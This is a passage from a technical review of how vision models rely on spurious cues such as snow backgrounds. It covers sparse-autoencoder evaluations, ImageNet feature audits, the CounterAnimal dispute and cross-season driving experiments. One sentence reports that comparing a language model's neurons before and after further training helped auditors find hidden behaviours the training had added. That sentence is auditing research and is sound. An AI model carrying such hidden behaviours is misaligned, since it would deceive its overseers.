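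One study tested how well the evidence people usually rely on explains a vision model's features. A language model saw two similar photographs and was asked which one activated a feature more, so guessing would be right half the time. Across four image collections and two vision models, its accuracy was 59% to 74% with a written description of the feature, 61% to 75% with the images that activated the feature most, and 68% to 77% when it also saw images that barely activated it. Adding edited pictures improved accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

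The test excluded every feature with more than 20% of its activity on the background, and those features matter most when the season changes. A feature active on snow could be as ambiguous as a highlighted patch of snow on an attribution map.

### Checking features against people's labels

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues also checked whether SAE features correspond to properties that people recognise. They mixed SAE features with ordinary units and rated each one as interpretable, possibly interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which kind it was. Both they and 16 people from outside the field rated the SAE features as more interpretable than the ordinary units in every layer of a vision transformer. The middle layers were the hardest to interpret, with features for properties such as vanishing points and the gap between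 two objects.

People may find a feature easy to name and still give it the wrong name. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, therefore compared features with existing labels, such as the colour and pattern of each part of a bird. They measured agreement with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

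For example, a feature active in 90 of 100 snowy pictures and 60 of 900 others would score 180/250 = 0.72 for snow. Because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may split one concept into several features, Klotz and colleagues also score up to three features together.

A match can still be accidental. A feature that responds to water might match "webbed feet" because ducks are often photographed on water. The researchers therefore used an image generator to change one property at a time, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and manually checked the results. After this edit, a sound "spotted breast" feature should switch on and the "plain breast" feature should switch off.

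They also repeated the tests on an untrained SAE and on random activity. Scores based on edited pictures fell almost to zero, as they should, and agreement with human labels clearly fell. But a common measure of whether each feature has a single meaning hardly changed, and another popular measure, of whether similar pictures stay close together, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Similarly, the attribution maps looked convincing even when the network was random.

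Larger SAEs often matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edited pictures. All of them scored well below a simple classifier trained directly on the labels, so the vision model contained information about the birds that the SAEs' features did not isolate. The method can't verify a feature unless someone has labelled the property it represents.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) cut each picture into 16 squares and used a model to describe each square in words, rather than using fixed labels. A language model then generated a possible explanation of a feature from the descriptions of five pictures that strongly activated it, and used that explanation to predict the feature's activity in ten other pictures. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so a perfect explanation scores 1.

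One study tested 27 combinations of sparse autoencoder (SAE), vision model and image collection. The SAEs reproduced 89% to 99% of the variation in the models' activity, but average explanation scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that people can understand the features. The usual quality measures also mostly disagreed with each other and with the explanation score.

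The low scores may exaggerate the problem, since a verbal description of a small square leaves out much of its content. A survey with 16 people and two features, "branches" and "water", supports the automatic score only weakly. Human and automatic scores had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

### Do two training runs find the same features?

If the features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) belong to the vision model, a second SAE trained from different random weights should find them too. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs for each of three settings, using SigLIP and DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions. Li paired each sampled feature with its closest match in another SAE, removed each one separately, and compared the effects on the vision model's output. A pair passed if the difference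 between the two effects was at most half the size of the sampled feature's effect.

| Vision model and layer | Features per SAE | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

When Li paired features with those of an SAE with random directions, none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the partners, either. The SAEs had therefore found something real in the vision models, but an engineer who trained only one would get a list of features that depended partly on chance. Combining several features from the second SAE hardly helped to match the missing ones, so they had not simply been split across several features.

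This suggests a precaution that takes little extra work, similar to Buckner's proposal to train many models and trust what recurs. An ecologist who finds a "snow" feature in one SAE could train four more and check whether removing the snow feature from each has the same effect. Failing to find a snow feature in one SAE is weaker evidence than finding one, because the classifier may still use snow.

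### Have sparse autoencoders found anything unexpected?

Kim and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to trace spurious cues in seven ImageNet classes. For example, graffiti contributed to the label "freight car". On average, a picture of the real object had an 85% chance of scoring higher than one with only the cue. Removing one feature per cue raised this to 90% and barely changed overall accuracy.

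The result shows that SAEs can isolate a spurious feature that the classifier uses, but not that they can find an unknown one. Earlier work had already reported the cues in all seven classes, and the researchers started from pictures that contained them.

*ConceptScope*, by Jinho Choi and colleagues, uses SAEs to search image collections for properties that occur unusually often with a label. It reports pairs of objects in ImageNet that previous annotations had not recorded. But a link in the training images becomes a spurious feature only if a classifier learns to use it, so each discovery still needs a test on the classifier.

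The choice of pictures also limits what an SAE can find. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) found features for landing gear and cabin windows in an aircraft classifier, along with some that mixed several parts. Sharma cropped every photograph to the aircraft, which removed most of the sky and runway. An SAE for a wildlife classifier would need uncropped pictures from every season, since one trained only on summer pictures would be unlikely to learn a separate feature for snow.

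### The neuron debate of 2026

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata, who had worked on the original curve detectors, argued that the field had given up on single units too early. Cammarata attributed the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's units to flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools, rather than to superposition. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data.

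This would make a wildlife classifier much easier to inspect, because the last layer's units feed directly into the labels. Someone could sort perhaps 2,000 units by their weight for "wolf" and check whether any near the top respond to snow. However, Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as easy to interpret.

Most of the detailed measurements come from language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these models' ordinary neurons give as sparse a description as SAE features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons one model needs at a time in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. inneratom-ai (2026) reports in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the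 tested parts of the model raised its prediction error by just 2.9%.

inneratom-ai then applied the same limit on error to 23 language models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold. A person reading a larger model would therefore have more neurons to look at, even if each was clean.

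Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, suggest that researchers had been judging neurons by the wrong evidence. A neuron can be active for unrelated inputs and still contribute the same thing each time. For example, one neuron was active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. Both times, it made the word "John", which is in both answers, more likely. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

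That method is harder to use on an image classifier. A language model's neurons can raise or lower the probability of many thousands of words, so researchers can describe a neuron by the words it affects. A wildlife classifier may have only 20 labels, and knowing that a unit in a middle layer raises the score for "wolf" doesn't show whether the unit detects ears or snow.

Vision transformers may also be harder to interpret than convolutional networks such as InceptionV1, which Cammarata studied. Kim and colleagues describe them as more polysemantic, and their blind raters scored ordinary units below SAE features in every layer. However, the raters judged units mainly by what activated them, which Shone and Dunlap consider misleading evidence. A fair comparison would also rate vision units by their effects on later layers.

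*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared individual neurons in language models before and after further training, and the differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the training had added. Engineers could make the same comparison on a general image model before and after training it on wildlife photographs, and look first at the units that changed most. The best evidence that units in image classifiers can reveal unsuspected cues comes from audits of ImageNet in which people inspected the important units class by class.

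## Audits of spurious features in widely used models

Several groups have searched ordinary ImageNet classifiers for spurious features that nobody planted. In each audit, a program picks out the features inside the network that contribute most to each label, and people look at pictures of each feature and decide whether it belongs to the object. The researchers then measure how the classifier's accuracy or confidence changes with the feature. Unlike TCAV, this procedure doesn't require anyone to suggest a cue in advance.

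### Labelling features as core or spurious

*Salient ImageNet* set the pattern. Singla and Feizi started from a ResNet-50 that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on pictures altered to fool the network. Such "robust" networks are less accurate on normal photographs, but people find their heatmaps and visualisations easier to read. The layer just before the labels has 2,048 units, and the researchers ranked them for each class by

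importance = average activity in pictures given that label × weight from the unit to the label.

The researchers kept the top five units for each of 232 classes. For each unit, five online workers saw the five pictures that activated it most, heatmaps of those pictures, and copies altered to increase its activity. The altered copies resolved some cases where the heatmaps were ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires.

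The workers said whether each feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 features were spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one.

Singla and Feizi measured how much a model relied on a feature by taking the 65 training pictures of a class in which the feature was most active and adding random noise to the region it responded to. In a standard ResNet-50, noise on the fingers lowered accuracy for "band aid" by 42 percentage points, and noise on the food lowered it for "plate" by 32. The follow-up study, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, repeated this with other networks. Noise on one background feature of loggerhead turtles reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 97% to 23%, CLIP's from 85% to 31%, and a vision transformer's from 77% to 46%.

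Noise is a crude test, though. Four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on core regions as from noise on spurious ones. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks barely distinguish between the two kinds of region, but the result could also mean that noise disturbs a network wherever it appears. They also warn that their method may miss cues that have no location in the picture, and the bluish tint of winter light is one such cue.

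### Comparing photographs with and without the cue

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang and Moayeri, 2022) extended the audit to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and replaced the noise with real photographs. People labelled 5,000 class-feature pairs and judged 630 of them, across 357 classes, to be spurious. For each image in a class, a program then put the activity of that class's spurious features on a common scale and averaged it. Sorting otter images by this average puts otters in water at one end and otters on land at the other.

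*Spuriosity Rankings* compared the accuracy of 89 models on the ten test pictures at each end of the ranking. Every model was 10 to 30 percentage points less accurate when the cues were absent. The gap varied about three times as much between classes as between models, and classes with large gaps in one model tended to have large gaps in another (average correlation 0.69). The paper concludes that the training pictures matter far more than the training method.

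Real photographs avoid the strangeness of noise, but they can differ in more than the cue. An otter on land may also be further away, in an unusual pose or half hidden. If cue-poor pictures are harder for such reasons, every model will do worse on them, and the models will agree about which classes suffer. A repair experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The researchers retrained only the last layer of five models, using the 100 most cue-poor training pictures of each class. The gap shrank to below 5 points, while overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random pictures per class did not close the gap. Because only the last layer changed, the earlier layers had evidently already detected enough of the otter.

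In about 16% of the classes, the cue lowered accuracy. The largest drop was for "car wheel", where models were 54 points less accurate when the cue, the body of the car, was prominent. The car body is a core feature of several other ImageNet classes, so the models predicted one of those classes instead. Nearly two thirds of the spurious features were core features of some other class. Many of these errors reflect doubtful labels, since a photograph of a whole car labelled "car wheel" could also correctly be labelled as a car.

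The method also works on small collections. The researchers kept an existing robust network fixed and fitted only a new last layer, which takes minutes, instead of training a new network. On a well-known set of celebrity portraits, where gender was already a known spurious cue for hair colour, this revealed that skin colour was probably another. An ecologist could do the same with wildlife photographs and inspect the top five units for "wolf".

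### Photographs of the cue alone

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for harmful cues, which trigger a label even when the object is absent. They also replaced single units with combinations of units. For each class, they used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main ways in which a set of examples varies, on the units' contributions to the class score. The score is then a constant plus one contribution from each component:

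score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + …

For each of the leading 128 components, a program altered a plain grey picture to raise that component's contribution. The researchers kept the ten components whose pictures the network assigned to the class most confidently. A person marked a component as spurious if its generated picture mainly showed something other than the object, the five training pictures with the highest contribution all contained that thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. The marking took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 230 classes remained.

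One spurious feature was the bird feeder for "hummingbird". A feeder is clearly visible in 15% of the hummingbird training pictures and partly visible in another 15%. The earlier audit missed it because the five most important units all responded to similar hummingbird pictures. Components have to differ from each other, so they pick out more varied groups of pictures than the units did. The earlier audit also missed graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala".

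To confirm the cues, Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million web photographs for ones with the cue but not the object. They found 179 photographs of graffiti with no freight car that four classifiers all labelled "freight car". This is more convincing than a test that adds noise to images, because the photographs were unaltered and three of the four classifiers were not used to find the cue.

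These audits succeeded where most explanations in the planted-cue experiments failed. Adebayo and colleagues' participants, for example, had to judge a whole model, often without warning of what might be wrong with it. The auditors instead asked a narrow question about one feature at a time, with several pictures of it side by side, and they searched the training set, where a learned cue is bound to appear. Auditing a thousand classes takes considerable work, but auditing a wildlife classifier with 20 labels would take only about 15 minutes at the same speed.

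No audit can show how many cues it missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. Applying this method to two lists of cues would require the two searches to miss cues independently. Both of these audits began with the last layer of a robust ResNet-50 and relied on people recognising an object in a heatmap, so they probably missed some of the same cues. Other researchers later reported another ImageNet cue, a watermark that classifiers associate with cartons.

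### SpuFix and its limits

Once someone has marked a component as spurious, the repair is simple. SpuFix, the method in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, subtracts the component's contribution from the class score whenever it is positive:

new score = score − Σ max(α, 0), over the spurious components.

No retraining is necessary. For a different network, a program finds the direction in that network's last layer that correlates most strongly with the original component across the training images, and subtracts that direction instead.

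The researchers tested SpuFix on 100 cues, with 75 photographs of each cue alone. They scored each classifier by the chance that it gives the class a higher probability for a picture of the object than for a picture of the cue alone. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. SpuFix raised the robust network's score from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the correct answers it lost had relied on the cue rather than the object, for instance when cropping had removed the hockey puck from a test picture labelled "puck". The best large models improved much less, with one rising from 0.919 to 0.925.

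SpuFix suits cues like the bird feeder, which appear in a minority of a class's pictures. It would do little for the wolf classifier whose label always depends on the snow. Contributions are measured from the class average, and 95% of the training wolves stand on snow, so the average snow contribution for wolves is 0.9 × 2.94 = 2.65. A snowy picture exceeds this average by only 0.29, and SpuFix would remove only that excess. On bare ground the contribution is negative, so SpuFix does not change it. The score for an animal that looks like a wolf therefore stays at −1.55, and the classifier would still label every wolf a husky in summer.

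### Fragments that mean nothing to people

People can label a feature only if they recognise it. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) looked for evidence that a network uses but a person would not recognise. Their program masks pixels one at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduces the network's confidence, until only a small fragment of the image remains.

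On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, three kinds of network were about as accurate with the best 5% of the pixels, roughly 50, as with the whole picture. Four people shown such fragments named 19% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Using a faster version of the program on ImageNet, the researchers found that a standard network needed only 9% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. For a pizza, those pixels were mostly on the plate and the table, and for a giant panda, they included bamboo.

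Carter and colleagues then trained new networks only on fragments. These networks classified fragments of test pictures almost as accurately as normal networks classify whole ones, while networks trained on random pixels scored 50% to 54%. The researchers conclude that the fragments contain real patterns in the data. However, a trained network that had seen the whole picture chose which pixels to keep, so the choice itself may have revealed its answer. The fragments also transferred poorly between networks trained on whole pictures. One network was 95% accurate on its own fragments, but a second network of the same design was only 26% accurate on them.

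Even a genuine fragment shows only what is enough for a confident answer, and the network may use much more when given the whole image. For example, the wolf classifier that gives the animal more weight than the snow still gives odds of 19 to 1 for "wolf", or 95% confidence, when the animal is masked out and only snow remains. Yet this classifier is right 98% of the time in summer. Photographs of a cue alone have the same limitation, but a feeder that makes a classifier miss a visible bee is stronger evidence that the classifier relies on the cue.

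Like Ilyas and colleagues, Carter and colleagues warn that a faithful explanation of such a network would look like nonsense, so explanation methods that favour what people expect to see can mislead.

### The texture debate

Some features that are hard to name may be textures. Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularized this idea in 2019 with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Convolutional networks mostly classified the pictures by texture, whereas people mostly used shape. This matters for a wildlife classifier because a winter coat changes an animal's texture more than its outline.

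Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to that experiment. The textures still contained colour and pieces of outline. They also covered the background as well as the object, so they filled more of the picture. Finally, people answered by clicking on small silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. More basically, a network that prefers texture when texture and shape are made to conflict may still depend on shape in ordinary photographs.

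For their own experiment, on 800 photographs, the table gives the share of its normal accuracy that each viewer kept.

| Viewer | Texture smoothed | Large-scale shape broken up | Local shape broken up | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

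The older ResNet-50's performance dropped most when images were cut into a grid of 36 squares and the squares were shuffled, which breaks up local shape. Modern training made this drop much smaller.

The experiment removed more shape than texture. By the researchers' measurements, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the shuffling left only 18% of the shape. A stronger filter would presumably have reduced the networks' performance more, but it would also have blurred the shapes. Shuffling also creates new edges between the squares. The results refute the idea that convolutional networks largely ignore shape, but they can't establish how much more the networks rely on shape than on texture.

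### Small animals at the edge of the frame

Most of these audits used networks designed before 2023, and newer and larger models may not have the same problem. On the photographs in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that show only a cue, models trained just on the thousand standard classes scored between 0.63 and 0.88. Models first trained on much larger collections scored about 0.88 to 0.93, but some cues, such as the US flag for "flagpole", still misled them badly. The researchers kept only photographs that fooled at least two of four classifiers, so the scores are useful for comparing models but don't show how often such errors occur.

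Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) point out in *Corner Cases* that ImageNet is also an easy test because its objects fill about half the picture on average and are usually near the centre. They cut out the rectangle around each object, filled the hole, and pasted the object back at a smaller size, either on its own background or on a random one. They call the result Hard-Spurious-ImageNet. ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network that is 86% accurate on normal pictures, scored as follows:

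| Object's share of the picture | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 77% | 67% | 61% |
| 14% | 74% | 70% | 51% | 46% |
| 6% | 60% | 50% | 20% | 15% |

Changing the background lowered accuracy by 12 points for a large object in the centre and by 39 points for a small one. Four other networks showed the same pattern and did even worse with small objects in the corner of a random background. Stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training pictures) raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on normal pictures but lowered it for objects of every size in the corner of a random background.

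The true effect is probably smaller than these numbers suggest. The pasted rectangle has visible edges, and the random background sometimes contains another object that the network could reasonably name. When the original annotators had missed a second goldfish, it stayed in the goldfish's own background and made that condition easier. Still, wildlife cameras photograph many small, off-centre animals, and a change from snow to grass should do the most harm in these pictures.

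### The dispute over CounterAnimal

For some years, CLIP and similar models seemed far less vulnerable to spurious features than ImageNet classifiers. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) objected that the usual tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, contains about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist, with backgrounds labelled by hand. For each animal, the "easy" group contains photographs with the background on which one CLIP model did best, and the "hard" group contains those with the background on which the model did worst.

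The CLIP model correctly identified 98% of polar bears on snow but only 71% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 88% in the sky to 42% in trees. The average drop was 30 points, but some of that drop was guaranteed because the researchers used this model to choose the groups. Accuracy also fell by 9 to 24 points in other CLIP models, and by less in ImageNet classifiers. Larger models had smaller drops, as did models trained on carefully filtered pictures. Adding more unfiltered pictures did not reliably reduce the drop.

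*Concept Regions Matter*, which appeared at a major computer vision conference in 2026, disputes the explanation. Pictures of vultures in the sky and in trees may differ in more than the background, since a vulture in the sky has its wings spread and one in a tree has them folded. The paper makes this point about the poses of flamingos. The researchers grouped the patches of each picture into regions, hid one region at a time from a CLIP model, and measured how much this weakened the match between picture and label. They counted an error as background-driven if the important regions lay mainly on the background.

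The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused only 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group. By this count, it explains little more than one point of the 14.5-point difference in error rates. In most of the errors, the model confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

The criticism of CounterAnimal is sound, since a fall in accuracy between two sets of different photographs doesn't prove that a model relies on the background. But the alternative count can miss errors caused by a missing background feature, because a map of important regions can't highlight something that isn't in the photograph. For example, a model might label a polar bear on grass "brown bear" because the snow that usually decides between the two labels is missing. The important regions would lie on the bear, and the researchers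 would record a confusion between similar animals. The method therefore undercounts the errors that a change of season should cause.

A second experiment in *Concept Regions Matter* provides better evidence. It took 50 pictures from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 different settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. People rated the edits 4.86 out of 5 for how well they preserved the object. CLIP's accuracy fell by 24 points on average, with drops ranging from almost nothing for some classes to more than 50 points for others. Differences in pose can't explain the drop, because every version showed the same animal or object, but flaws in the edited pictures may explain part of it.

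The researchers also tested 18 CLIP models on objects of different sizes. Shrinking the object raised the share of errors caused by the background for every model. Across the models, this share ranged from 14% to 36% before shrinking and from 28% to 51% after. This agrees with the results for small objects in *Corner Cases*, although the two studies used different models and made their pictures in different ways. Even one of the largest models made a third of its errors on small objects because of the background.

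In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, a third group (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) removed the backgrounds altogether. They used a segmentation model to outline each object, then classified each one separately against plain grey. Accuracy improved on all five image collections they tested, including CounterAnimal. But the program also enlarged each object to fill the picture, so some of the gain may come from size. In one version of the test, the program chose the outline that gave the correct label the highest probability, which is only possible when the label is already known.

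*SwordBench* (2026) still describes the CounterAnimal losses as a sign that CLIP relies partly on the background. That is probably true, but CounterAnimal alone can't show how much of the loss the background causes.

CLIP also has failures that a search for misleading backgrounds would miss. *From What to How* (2025) flagged parts of CLIP models that contributed more strongly to a class than expected, and people who inspected them found more than 220 failures. Some involved ordinary spurious cues, while others came from writing in the picture or from labels with two meanings, such as "crane". The CLIP models were less affected by spurious cues than the ordinary classifiers in the comparison, but more affected by writing and ambiguous names. Many wildlife cameras print the date and temperature on each photograph, so it could be worth checking for ecologists whether a model uses that text as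 a cue.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models such as GPT-4o take a picture and a question and answer in words. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, searched for spurious cues in these models by working backwards from their mistakes:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about photographs and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o examined its own errors and attributed 1,717 of them to a spurious cue.
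3. People agreed in 194 cases.
4. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. The researchers kept the case if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the cue.

This left 124 cues. Ski poles, for example, made a model say that someone who was walking was skiing.

The researchers then tested 15 models on the 124 original photographs. The best scored 38%, below the 41% expected from guessing, although the same models scored 64% to 85% on ordinary questions. The scores are low partly because the test included only questions that GPT-4o had already got wrong. The generated pictures are a fairer test, and the best model scored 51% on them. Yang and colleagues confirmed a spurious cue in only about 1% of GPT-4o's errors, but the true share could be much higher because the search relied on GPT-4o to recognise its own mistakes.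 All 15 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how the models of late 2026 would do.

Telling GPT-4o to look out for spurious features raised its score on the original photographs from 16% to 42%. Training had a larger effect. A small open model trained on generated pictures for some of the cues improved from 35% to 78% on photographs with other cues, so it had learned something more general than a list of cues to ignore. But it lost 14 points on ordinary questions, where relying on spurious features had often led it to the right answer.

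## Experiments that train in one season and test in another

The most direct way to measure how much a change of season harms a model is to train it in one season and test it in another. Researchers have done this in three experiments, on steering a car, finding lane markings and filling a digger's bucket. The drop in performance ranged from almost nothing to nearly total failure. The researchers did not check which features the models relied on, so readers have to infer the cause from the pattern of the results.

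### Five factors in a driving simulator

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, studied networks that steer a car from camera images. They classified each drive by scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time (day or night) and other road users (cars or animals). They trained a network on drives with one combination of these five factors, such as a dry summer day on a rural road with cars, and then tested it on combinations that differed in one, two or three factors.

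The tests run in VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into scenes a network can steer through. Each steering decision changes the next image, so a small error can grow until the car leaves its lane. An episode lasts 200 steps, just under seven seconds, and the network succeeds if the episode doesn't stop early. Mallak and Maalouf ran 100 episodes per condition and measured how far each network's success rate fell below its rate in the conditions it was trained on.

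| Single change | Average drop |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Summer to spring | 15% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Autumn to spring | 85% |

Season looks like a fairly minor factor in every row except the last, and that row is somewhat doubtful because it rests on too few networks. The 100 test episodes are enough, since chance would move a success rate of 15% by only a few points. Going by the order in which Mallak and Maalouf write their other pairs, the row describes training in autumn and driving in spring. The only autumn-trained network they name learned from a single recorded drive, while the summer-trained ones learned from five or fourteen. It may have failed because of the season or because it had seen so little data, although its average success across all unfamiliar conditions was 51.5%, higher than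 that of a network trained on five spring drives. The row shows that performance can collapse between seasons, but 85% is a poor estimate of the usual loss.

The 10% and 15% are averages over very different networks. Some were trained from scratch, and others were trained only to steer, using frozen features from a large pretrained model. With features from BLIP-2, a model trained on captioned pictures, a summer-trained network succeeded in 96.6% of episodes in autumn, 98.2% in spring and 99.1% in snowy winter. If the averages include this network, as they appear to, some of the others must have lost considerably more than 10% or 15%. BLIP-2 takes over two seconds per picture, which is too slow for a real car. Features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, took about 40 milliseconds and gave 84% success across all unfamiliar conditions, compared with 57% for a similar network without them.

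The BLIP-2 result also narrows down the cause. One network followed the road almost perfectly in every season, so the season had not hidden the road or ruined the pictures. A steering network has no classes, which rules out a change in the class mix. That leaves two of the four routes of seasonal loss. Either the weaker networks relied on something beside the road, such as a green verge, or they recognised the road only as it looks in one season. Recolouring only the verge might have shown which. The comparison between seasons is also complicated because VISTA builds its scenes from recordings, so a drive from another season may also be on another road.

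### Why combined changes do not add up

The average drop for a city at night was 29%, slightly less than the 31% drop from either city scenes or darkness alone. By contrast, going from spring to summer and from day to night together caused an 81% drop.

These averages probably cover different networks, since a spring-to-summer figure requires a network trained in spring. The summer-trained BLIP-2 network allows a cleaner comparison:

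| Test condition | Success |
|---|---|
| Rural summer day, dry (as in training) | 100% |
| Rural, night | 92.1% |
| Urban, day | 60.6% |
| Urban, night | 84.8% |
| Urban, day, rain | 80.7% |

This network performed better in the city both at night and in rain. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may bring out useful edges at night. The network could also have done better because the night and rain recordings showed easier streets.

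There are also more general reasons not to expect the loss from two changes together to equal the sum of their separate losses. Two independent changes that each reduce success by 31% would leave 0.69 × 0.69 = 48% success, a loss of 52% rather than 62%. Two changes can also remove the same cue. For example, snow and darkness can both hide the green of a verge, so if snow has already covered it, darkness causes no further loss of that cue. The combined loss can also exceed the sum, as in the wolf example, where the classifier could handle bare ground or a thinner summer coat but not both.

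Grouping results by how many factors change can also mislead readers. Mallak and Maalouf recommend training on snowy winter drives if only one factor is likely to change, because a winter-trained network then succeeded in 98% of episodes, compared with 65% for a summer-trained one. But going from snowy winter to dry summer changes two factors, season and weather, so the 98% doesn't include it. When two factors changed, the networks performed about equally, at 49% and 50%.

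### Lane markings under snow

The cause of failure is easier to see in deep snow. For *SnowyLane*, Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025) rendered 80,000 frames of artificial rural roads modelled on German ones, in summer and with three depths of snow. They trained three lane detectors on summer frames and counted a point on a lane marking as correct if the detector placed it within five pixels of its true position.

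| Test frames | SCNN | RESA | UFLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Light snow | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Deep snow | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| Deep snow, after training on snow | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

In the deep-snow frames, neither the markings nor the asphalt is visible, so snow harms SCNN and RESA by removing a core cue. But the same designs recovered most of their accuracy after training on snowy frames, which means the pictures still contained evidence of where the lanes ran, perhaps in the banks left by snowploughs. In summer, the detectors could find the lanes without that evidence because the painted lines were enough.

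UFLD hardly needed the lines. Gamerdinger and colleagues think it had learned from the summer frames that every road has two lanes of fixed width. If so, it relied on a spurious feature, a regularity of the dataset, that happened to protect it from the effects of snow. It would presumably also draw two lanes on a three-lane road. Showing it a plain white picture would have been an easy test of this explanation.

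Another failure in the same study looks more like a broken background cue. German rural roads have white posts on both sides, and the researchers also trained detectors to find these posts and calculated the lanes from them. Two camera-based detectors located 58% of lane points correctly this way in summer, but none in snow, even light snow. The posts had not changed, but the green behind them had turned white, and Gamerdinger and colleagues attribute the failure to the lost contrast. After training on snow, the two detectors scored 73% and 74% in deep snow, so the posts were still visible enough to find. Detectors using LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, worked in snow without winter training.

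Most of the numbers are consistent with each other, but SCNN's reported score of 0.04 on all three snow depths combined is hard to reconcile with its score of 0.56 on light snow alone.

Steering networks that used LiDAR performed much worse in real snow. In *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022) trained steering networks on drives recorded from May to October on Estonian rally tracks. They tested the networks on a 4.3 km stretch, with a safety driver who took over whenever the car seemed in danger. In late November, before the snow, the LiDAR networks drove about 4,000 metres per intervention. In February, on the same stretch under snow, they drove 226 to 425 metres per intervention.

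These networks drove only slightly worse at night, so poor light was not the problem. Piled snow differs from the plants it buries in shape and in how it reflects the laser, so the edges of the road itself change. The roadside posts in *SnowyLane* kept their shape, which may be why LiDAR still found them. Camera networks left the Estonian road immediately, but the team had accidentally swapped the red and blue channels of the images. Tampuu and colleagues doubt that correct colours would have helped much, but the mistake still makes the camera result weak evidence about snow.

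### A wheel loader in three seasons

Strokina, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Rewards From Observation for Sequential Tasks*, worked with a robotic wheel loader that drives into a pile, fills its bucket and lifts it. The robot needs to know from its camera when the job is finished. The researchers trained classifiers to answer "finished" or "not finished" for each frame and tested them across seasons. One of the best, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), had these accuracies:

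| Trained on | Tested in summer | Tested in autumn | Tested in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 99% | 75% | 90% |
| Autumn | 79% | 95% | 92% |
| Winter | 79% | 78% | 97% |

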